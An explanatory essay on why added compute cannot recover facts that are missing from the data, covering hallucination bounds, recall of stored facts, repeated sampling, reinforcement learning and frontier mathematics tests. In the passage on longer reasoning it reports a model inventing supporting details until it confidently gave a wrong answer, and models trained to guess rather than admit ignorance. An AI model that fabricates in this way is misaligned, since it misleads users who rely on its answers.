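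In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact arbitrary if it can't be derived from a rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, and where. The sum of two very long numbers isn't arbitrary, even if nobody has ever added them, because the rules of addition determine it.

### Why processing adds nothing

Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, has a theorem that covers the birthday. Let X be the unknown fact, D the data and Z anything that a program computes from D. The program has no access to X except through D. Then

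I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. In words, processing data cannot increase what they reveal about the unknown.

The proof adds up what D and Z together reveal about X in two different orders. Starting with D gives I(X; D), and Z then adds nothing, because the program computed it from D alone. Starting with Z gives I(X; Z), and D then adds zero or more. The two totals must be equal, so I(X; Z) cannot be larger than I(X; D).

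Identifying a woman's birthday among 365 days takes log2(365), or about 8.5 bits. If the data show only that she was born in autumn, 91 days remain. The uncertainty falls to 6.5 bits, so the data hold 2 bits about the date, and the best guess has a 1 in 91 chance of being right. Running a program for a century, or having it write a trillion tokens about her and train a new model on them, would not improve those odds.

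The theorem is strict, but the floor it sets applies only to facts that have left no trace in D, even an indirect one. A photograph of a cake, a remark about a star sign and a school's age rules may together determine a birth date that nobody has written down. Finding and combining such traces takes compute, so more compute helps until the program has extracted all the information in them.

Repeated guessing doesn't remove this limit either. If the woman used her birthday as the code for a lock, a program could open the lock within 365 attempts, but it would be getting new data about her birthday from the lock, because each failed attempt rules out one more day.

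### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a bound on how often language models get arbitrary facts wrong. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

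In their mathematical model, a training set has N examples, each a question with its answer. The right answers are random, so knowing one is no help with another. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any training algorithm then produces a model whose error rate is at least

sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

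Here m is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

With a singleton rate of 20 percent and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 18 percent of the answers wrong. With only a million examples, the bound drops to about 8 percent, so it is informative mainly for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a fast algorithm can reach an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly exact for large N.

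Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even if a model memorises them, because they can be used to estimate how much the text left out. Alan Turing worked out that if 20 percent of the items in a large sample occur only once, about 20 percent of future items will be ones the sample doesn't contain. The model has to guess on those. The formula has no term for compute, so a developer can reduce the guessing only with data that include more of the facts.

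The bound applies to errors, which a model can avoid by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a calculator and a fixed database of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. That system would be more honest, but it still couldn't supply the birthday. Developers also have a reason to train models to guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai's team examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits ignorance. Users then see a confident date even when the model doesn't know the answer.

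### Missing information and missing effort

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to work it out. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and got 1. The question contained all the information, and V3 only needed more computation to answer it. An encrypted message is a much harder case of the same kind, because the scrambled text may completely determine the original, but recovering it without the key takes more compute than anyone has.

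Either kind of failure can occur in the planted clique problem, a puzzle from computer science. Someone tosses a coin for each pair among n people to decide whether the two know each other, then secretly chooses k of the people and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find the hidden group from the full list of who knows whom.

Groups in which everyone knows everyone also arise by chance. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k people, and each choice contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2, so the expected number of chance groups is

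C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

For a million people, this comes to about 10^44 groups of 20, about 130 groups of 33, and less than a thousandth of a group of 34. A hidden group of 20 looks exactly like about 10^44 others, each equally likely to be the right one, so no algorithm can do better than pick one at random. For very large n, the count falls below one at a group size of about 2 log2(n). For a million people, that formula gives 40, which is slightly too high.

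Above the changeover, the list of acquaintances almost always determines the group, and someone with unlimited compute could find it by checking every possible group. For a group of 100 among a million people, there are about 10^442 to check. Faster methods exist, but when the group is much smaller than the square root of n, the number of people, every known method takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

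Finding the group becomes easy when its size is around the square root of n, which is 1,000 people here. A typical person has 500,000 acquaintances, give or take 500. A member of a hidden group of 5,000 has about 2,500 more, so counting acquaintances reveals the group. In a group of 1,000, each member has only about 500 more, which is within normal variation, but linear algebra can still pick out the pattern the members form together.

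Only the lower limit has been proven. Researchers have looked for a fast method for the middle range since the 1990s and have shown that several large families of algorithms fail, but nobody has ruled out every algorithm. A new algorithm could still make groups of 100 easy to find, but none could find groups of 20, because the list of acquaintances doesn't contain the answer.

### What calculation can create

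*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that synthetic data can be useful, and that the opposite conclusion, which the data processing inequality seems to support at face value, is badly wrong. Its example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from no human games. The program started with the rules and played against itself until it was better than any person. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, yet the trained model is large and obviously contains a great deal that its designers could use.

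The puzzle arises because the classical theory assumes that whoever receives the data has unlimited compute. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position directly from the rules, so self-play would reveal nothing new. Real players and programs can't do this, so self-play gives them usable knowledge they didn't have before. Mathematicians similarly gain knowledge when they derive a theorem from axioms that everyone already knew.

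Calculation can also make data look more random than they are. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited compute could try every possible seed and then predict the string. But if the generator is good, nobody with realistic compute can distinguish the string from random digits. So what counts as information depends on how much compute the observer has.

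Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account. For a given compute limit, they look for the shortest complete description of the data, made up of a model and a list of whatever the model failed to predict. The size of the model is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the rest is unpredictable content. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. A file of random passwords has almost no epiplexity, because the only things to learn from it are the passwords themselves.

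The structure in data can even include patterns that are not in the rules that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules don't define any shapes, but shapes form that move across the grid and collide. An observer with enough compute can simulate every cell, while one with less does better by learning how the shapes behave.

These are good reasons to expect more from synthetic data than the inequality seems to allow, but they don't help a model find the woman's birthday. In self-play, proofs and the Game of Life, the data already contain rules that determine the answer, and compute works out the consequences. No such rule determines her birthday, this morning's temperature at a particular spot, the number of patients who recovered in a trial, or the genes of a microbe on an unexplored patch of seabed.

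Many questions need both rules and measurements. A weather forecast, for example, depends on the laws of physics and on measurements of today's air. Because weather is chaotic, small errors in those measurements grow, and beyond some point a bigger computer can't improve the forecast without better measurements. A bigger computer can still help estimate typical weather for the season, and Finzi and colleagues make this point about chaotic systems in general.

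Biology is harder to classify. An enzyme's behaviour follows from its sequence, its surroundings and the laws of physics, so in principle enough compute could predict it without an experiment. In practice the exact calculation is usually out of reach, and a laboratory test is much cheaper. The obstacle here is computational effort, as it is when finding a group of 100 in the clique problem. The question of which enzyme sequences exist in nature is closer to the birthday example, because the answer depends on countless accidents of evolution that no model's data record.

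### What models store and what they can retrieve

A model may fail to recall a fact even if it was in the training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a model never stored a fact and how often it stored the fact but can't recall it. They built a test, WikiProfile, from 2,150 Wikipedia facts and had 13 models answer each question eight times.

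To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If more than half of its gradable answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage. Two followed the order of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as known only if the model passed all four.

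The frontier models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning), they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without it. By rough arithmetic, 9 to 20 percent of the facts were encoded but could not be recalled even with thinking.

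Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four tests to count as knowing it. A model that passed each of four unrelated questions 90 percent of the time would pass all four only 66 percent of the time. But the definitions can't explain everything the team found, because models also had trouble producing information they had encoded. Frontier models had encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but they often recalled the obscure ones at a rate more than 25 percentage points lower. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they had four answers to choose from.

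In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, without search access, to see how longer thinking affected their answers. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, also from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 percent on one set when the researchers raised the effort from low to medium. High effort took more than twice as many tokens and brought no further gain.

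Longer reasoning often made wrong answers more common. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new errors on that set were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details until it was "fairly sure" of a wrong answer.

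The two studies appear to conflict because they measured different things. Calderon's team compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared a little thinking with a lot. Zhao's team agrees that switching thinking on can help, but says the gain from further thinking levels off. The data processing inequality would lead us to expect this, because a trained model's parameters hold a fixed amount of information about each fact and reasoning can only retrieve it.

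Zhao and colleagues use the inequality to explain their results, but levelling off doesn't prove that a model has recalled everything it has stored. In the WikiProfile test, models missed facts they had encoded even when they were thinking. Better training might therefore improve recall further, at least for facts as well documented as those in Wikipedia. Zhao's questions may include more facts that the models never stored than WikiProfile does, either because the training text lacked them or because the parameters had no room.

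Testing models on facts from Wikipedia also can't show how they handle undocumented ones. Calderon's team chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, and used web searches to discard questions with more than one answer. A score of 95 to 98 percent therefore applies to well-documented facts. To test the floor itself, researchers would need facts they had checked privately and kept out of every dataset. A model could do no better on arbitrary facts of that kind than say it doesn't know.

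### How experiments supply missing facts

Someone has to observe an unrecorded fact before a model can use it, and in science this usually means an experiment. A disputed discovery in September 2026 shows how much a model can learn from existing measurements and where it needs new ones. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented early results from Anthropic's new biology laboratory. About 950 agents running on Anthropic's model Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look.

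One agent noticed an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the gene for one of these enzymes were a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA and a gene for an unknown protein. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported, so Anthropic claimed only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

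Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript on the enzymes. His group had also shared with Claude its analysis of data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA produced during infection by such viruses. Anthropic's agents used the data from that experiment to support their finding.

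Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on what he had shared. The company denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, since people in the field do similar work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Without a record of exactly what the agents did, outsiders can't settle the question.

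Compute did not supply an unrecorded fact in either version. If Anthropic is right, its agents found a pattern in DNA already collected from soil, seawater and other habitats, and checked it against an existing experiment. Nobody had published the pattern, but the information was in the data, so the missing input was effort. If Mestre's suspicion is right, some of the information reached the model through his unpublished notes, which drew on the same kinds of measurement.

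The agents' search did not show what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Anthropic says its first experiments suggest the system could be programmable, like CRISPR. Human scientists ran those experiments, and other researchers have not yet reviewed the results.

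### Where measurements are already the bottleneck

Researchers in some fields already produce designs faster than laboratories can test them. At Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, researchers used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that collects chemical research, judges that building such viruses and finding out which are viable is now a bigger obstacle to using them as medicine than computing is. As genomes get longer, the number of designs that laboratories must build and screen rises much faster than the computing needed to model them.

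Better models can still reduce the number of tests. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) described a trial in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and are a common starting point for drugs. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical projects. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory with a 10 percent success rate must test 29 designs for a 95 percent chance of finding one that binds, while a laboratory with a 35 percent success rate must test 7.

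These figures come from the company that makes the model, and a binder needs much more work to become a drug. If the figures are accurate, the saving is real, but most designs failed, and it took laboratory tests to show which ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's observation that AI has advanced more slowly in the life sciences than in mathematics because checking a result in the life sciences is expensive.

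Search tools help with a different problem, finding facts that someone has already recorded. Laura Luebbert's team asked several AI agents to collect genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and design tests. Even the strongest models weren't reliable enough, but *agents in biology* reports that accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent with a dedicated retrieval program. The program made up for poor retrieval using very little compute, but it could return only sequences that a laboratory had already read and uploaded.

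Sensors and automated laboratories go further, because they add new observations to the data. A network of thermometers records temperatures that nobody had written down, and a robot can run experiments through the night. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment. In the production function, these machines increase L, the scarce input, and so raise the ceiling on output. Compute still can't replace L, because each new fact needs a sample, an instrument and time to run the experiment.

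When no data record a fact, the floor already applies, and more compute makes no difference. How much this limits a whole field depends on how many of its open questions are like the birthday. Whether a protein binds to its target follows from physics, so no theorem prevents the number of tests per success from falling from 29 to 7 and eventually to one, or even to zero if researchers come to trust the prediction. But a biologist who wants to know which microbes live in an unexplored trench will still have to send something down to collect them.

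## Can more attempts make up for a weaker model?

A model can have all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. The simplest remedy is to let it try again. Each new attempt uses more test-time compute, which is the compute used for answering rather than training (a longer chain of reasoning also uses more). Extra attempts help only if something picks out the right one. For now, we assume a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and no wrong ones.

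Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is small, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent after 1/p attempts and 95 percent after 3/p.

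Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, paid $0.0072 for each attempt by a DeepSeek model to fix a fault in a program. At that price, the average cost of a first success would be:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $0.72 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | $7,200 |
| 1 in 10^30 | 10^30 | $7 × 10^27 |

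The last figure equals about 70 trillion years of world economic output. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would take 50 years to increase by a factor of 10^30.

Chances that small arise easily. If an answer requires 100 correct choices in a row and a model gets each one right half the time, p is (1/2)^100, or about 1 in 10^30. A model that gets each choice right 90 percent of the time has a p of about 1 in 38,000. The weaker model would need more than 10^25 times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

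### Why p is rarely exactly zero

A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so any answer could in principle come out. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. In mathematics, a perfect checker even makes the model unnecessary. A program could write out every possible text in order of length, submit each one as a proof, and eventually find a proof if one exists. In principle, then, the model needs no minimum ability. In practice, it takes a great many attempts to make up for a little missing ability, a poor ratio like the one Ord described for training compute, and the ratio gets worse as the problems get harder.

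Some settings make p exactly zero. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, discarded the least likely tokens at each step, as many developers do, and stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. A solution that needs a discarded token or a longer answer can never appear under these settings, but changing them removes the problem. If mathematicians' axioms can neither prove nor disprove a conjecture, p is zero under any settings, for every model and every person.

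### Why averages mislead

Using a model's average score as p in the formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems. A single run solved 29 percent of them. Under that assumption, eight runs would have solved 94 percent.

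| Runs | Coverage if all problems were equally hard | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 8 | 94% | 43% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 45% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 46% |

The problems varied widely in difficulty. GPT-5 solved some almost every time, so repeating those runs gained almost nothing, and it had little or no chance on many others. More attempts would help a model that solves each problem 29 percent of the time, but not one that always solves the same 29 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, even though both average 29 percent.

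Brown and colleagues had seen a more gradual version of this in 2024, when they took up to 10,000 attempts per problem from several models that are now old. Pythia-160M, a tiny model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27 percent of a set of mathematics problems on one attempt and 57 percent within 10,000. With equal difficulty, it would have passed 90 percent before the thousandth attempt. The team found that coverage often followed a power law, which in the form used by later researchers is

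−ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. The fit was rougher than for training scaling laws, and one Llama model's results on formal proofs strayed well away from it.

The power law was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on each of 128 mathematics problems and traced the power law to how difficulty varies across problems. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then after k attempts a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and probably not those with p well below it. The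 unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k.

Suppose 40 percent of the problems have a p below 1 in 10, 20 percent below 1 in 100, and 10 percent below 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the unsolved share, which is a power law with an exponent b of about 0.3. Schaeffer's team proved that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The few extremely hard problems determine the shape of the curve at large k. If no problem were that hard, the unsolved share would fall faster than any power law.

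This also gives a way to forecast coverage with less compute. A researcher can estimate p for each problem from a modest number of attempts, fit a distribution to the estimates and calculate the curve from it. On simulated data, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. The researcher still has to guess the shape of the distribution below the smallest p that the attempts can detect.

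If some problems have a p of exactly zero, coverage levels off below 100 percent. GPT-5's results fit this pattern, since each doubling of the runs gained about one percentage point less than the last. Epoch AI extrapolated that coverage would level off below 50 percent. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. But Epoch AI acknowledged that its experiment could not distinguish impossible problems from those with a small but nonzero p. For example, a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, has a p of 1 in 1,024, and GPT-5 would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

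### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so it should raise p. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only increases how often it gives answers it could already produce. If it does only the second, the base model (the model before this training) would match the trained one given enough attempts.

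The dispute centres on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Training had made the models favour approaches that usually worked, so they less often tried the rarer ones that occasionally solved a hard problem.

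In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with up to 256 attempts per problem. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The problems came from MATH500, a set of competition questions, and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, so these models became more reliable without solving more problems.

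Cai and colleagues explain this with the training rule. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt that is right gets a reward of 1 and each that is wrong gets 0. The training signal for an attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of getting any signal from a hard problem follows the coverage formula. With 16 attempts in a group and a p of 1 in a million, only about one group in 60,000 contains a success.

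They got past this limit by giving the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems it had solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they used about 20 such solutions and then did more reinforcement learning. Coverage at 256 attempts rose to 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. This shows that a small amount of outside help can move the limit. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can move it, because the teacher supplied the missing ideas.

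There is also evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build a new ability out of smaller ones. A model that practises steps it can sometimes do becomes reliable at each, and can then complete a long chain it would almost never have completed before. In the 100-step example, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 90 percent makes a practically unsolvable problem solvable in about 38,000 attempts.

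The model has gained an ability by any practical standard, although by one definition nothing new has happened, because the solution always had some probability. Much of the dispute is about which definition to use. A test with 256 attempts cannot settle the rest, because a problem whose chance of success per attempt, p, rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 will probably look unsolved both times.

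Lucky guesses can also inflate scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly 256 times per problem would get 23 percent of them right. Luck helps a model more when its answers vary more, which favours base models in these comparisons. Luck probably also accounts for part of Pythia's 57 percent, because Brown's team counted any attempt with the right final answer as correct. Most of Epoch AI's problems have very large numbers or complicated expressions as answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

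In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for the decisions that reinforcement learning had changed. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10 to 19.3 percent with one attempt per problem. Then they had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain.

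| Coverage on 120 AIME problems | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |

So the base model could already write nearly all of a good solution, but went wrong at a few points. Within 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent, which fits the view that training had removed some useful variety. Getting variety this way takes a lot of compute, because both models have to run at every step.

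The same experiments count against the idea that training only strengthens the base model's existing preferences. Zhang's team tried a sampling method that favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, at least with these settings. At the critical points, the trained model often chose options that the base model would not have ranked first.

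For models of this size and training of this length, most of the gain seems to be in reliability, which more attempts could also provide. These results are much weaker evidence about frontier models, which get far more reinforcement learning than a research group can afford.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A test at the frontier can avoid lucky guesses by asking for proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes such a test, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the questions posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the assumption of a perfect checker very nearly holds.

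Five models had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but at a cost of $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated costs during the run using a cheaper model's rates, and later excluded any result that cost more than $300 at Astra's actual prices.

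Each attempt was already a long search, with many failed ideas along the way. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture settled. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra results cost more than $65,000 each. This comparison overstates the fall in returns, because some of the money went to solving conjectures 74 and 126 again.

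Of the 63 conjectures left, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. If Astra had a 5 percent chance on each attempt, it would have succeeded eight or nine times on average. Its chance on most of these conjectures is therefore probably lower, while on two others it succeeded every time. This is the spread of difficulty that Schaeffer's team described, and it looks like a cap. But about three attempts per conjecture are too few to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of success from zero. At $300 an attempt, a 1 in 1,000 chance would mean an average cost of $300,000 per solution.

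A failure may also come from having to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may have found arguments that it did not have the resources to formalise.

The apparent cap did not last. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. Many of the new solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI had released earlier that month. Astra had solved five of the 17 itself and had failed at least once on each of the other twelve.

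The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. If that is accurate, a better model did with little searching what Astra had not done in repeated attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI also did not publish how much compute it used on each problem.

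Existing models can also sometimes solve problems that no one has tried them on. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of the results in ordinary chats. Their chance of success per attempt, p, had apparently been reasonable on that problem all along. Proving the result was easier the second time, though, because knowing that a problem is solvable helps in choosing which problems to attempt.

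### How many attempts is a better model worth?

Brown and colleagues found that, within one family of models, coverage curves had similar shapes when they plotted attempts on a logarithmic scale, with better models' curves shifted to the left. This suggests a way to estimate how many attempts by a smaller model match a given number by a larger one. If one attempt by the larger model matches ten by the smaller, then 100 attempts by the larger match about 1,000 by the smaller.

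The rate depends heavily on the task. The team compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has about nine times the parameters and uses about nine times the compute per token. When both had the same compute for answering, the small model always had higher coverage on MATH and two other sets of math problems, while the large model almost always had higher coverage on the competitive programming problems in CodeContests. If Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the large model also took about nine times the training compute. In that case, nine times the attempts could replace nine times the training compute in 2024 on the math problems, but usually not on the programming problems.

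Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten attempts by GPT-5.4 solved as large a share of Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's mathematics test, as one attempt by the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. Like other later comparisons, this one does not isolate the effect of training compute.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Test | Attempts to match one by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
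| Llama-3-8B (2024) | Llama-3-70B | MATH | At most about 9 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | Llama-3-70B | CodeContests | Usually more than 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (2026) | The same after reinforcement learning | AIME | Between 2 and 16 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 10 |

These rates apply to neighbouring models on problems that the weaker one can sometimes solve. When the gap between models is larger, more attempts no longer make up for the weaker model. None of the Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training text contained little code.

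When more attempts do work, they can take far less compute than more training. By the usual approximations, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^14. Making ten attempts at every question instead of one would add less compute than a tenfold increase in training until users had asked about 42 billion questions. A developer with a handful of open problems would therefore try more attempts first, but for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the extra training would soon take less compute than the extra attempts.

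The cap has not held back progress so far, because better base models have kept raising it. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had together solved 57 percent of the problems on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and guessed that unlimited attempts with the same models would solve less than 70 percent. In 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

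New models also become more reliable on problems that earlier ones solved only occasionally. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that earlier models had solved 13 Tier 4 problems between them before GPT-5.2 Pro set its record. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and 4 new ones. Repeated attempts with earlier models had therefore already solved most of the problems it solved, but more than a quarter were new.

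The model's ability is therefore a method-dependent floor, which limits a particular model at a particular budget. This floor would matter much more if base models stopped improving, for instance because training text ran short. Developers would then have to rely on more attempts, with returns that follow the power law. With the exponent of 0.3 from the earlier example, halving the unsolved share takes ten times the attempts, which would take 20 months if compute grew fourfold a year. If compute grew 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, halving the share would take two and a half years, and cutting it to an eighth would take seven and a half.

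## Can more attempts help when nothing reliable checks them?

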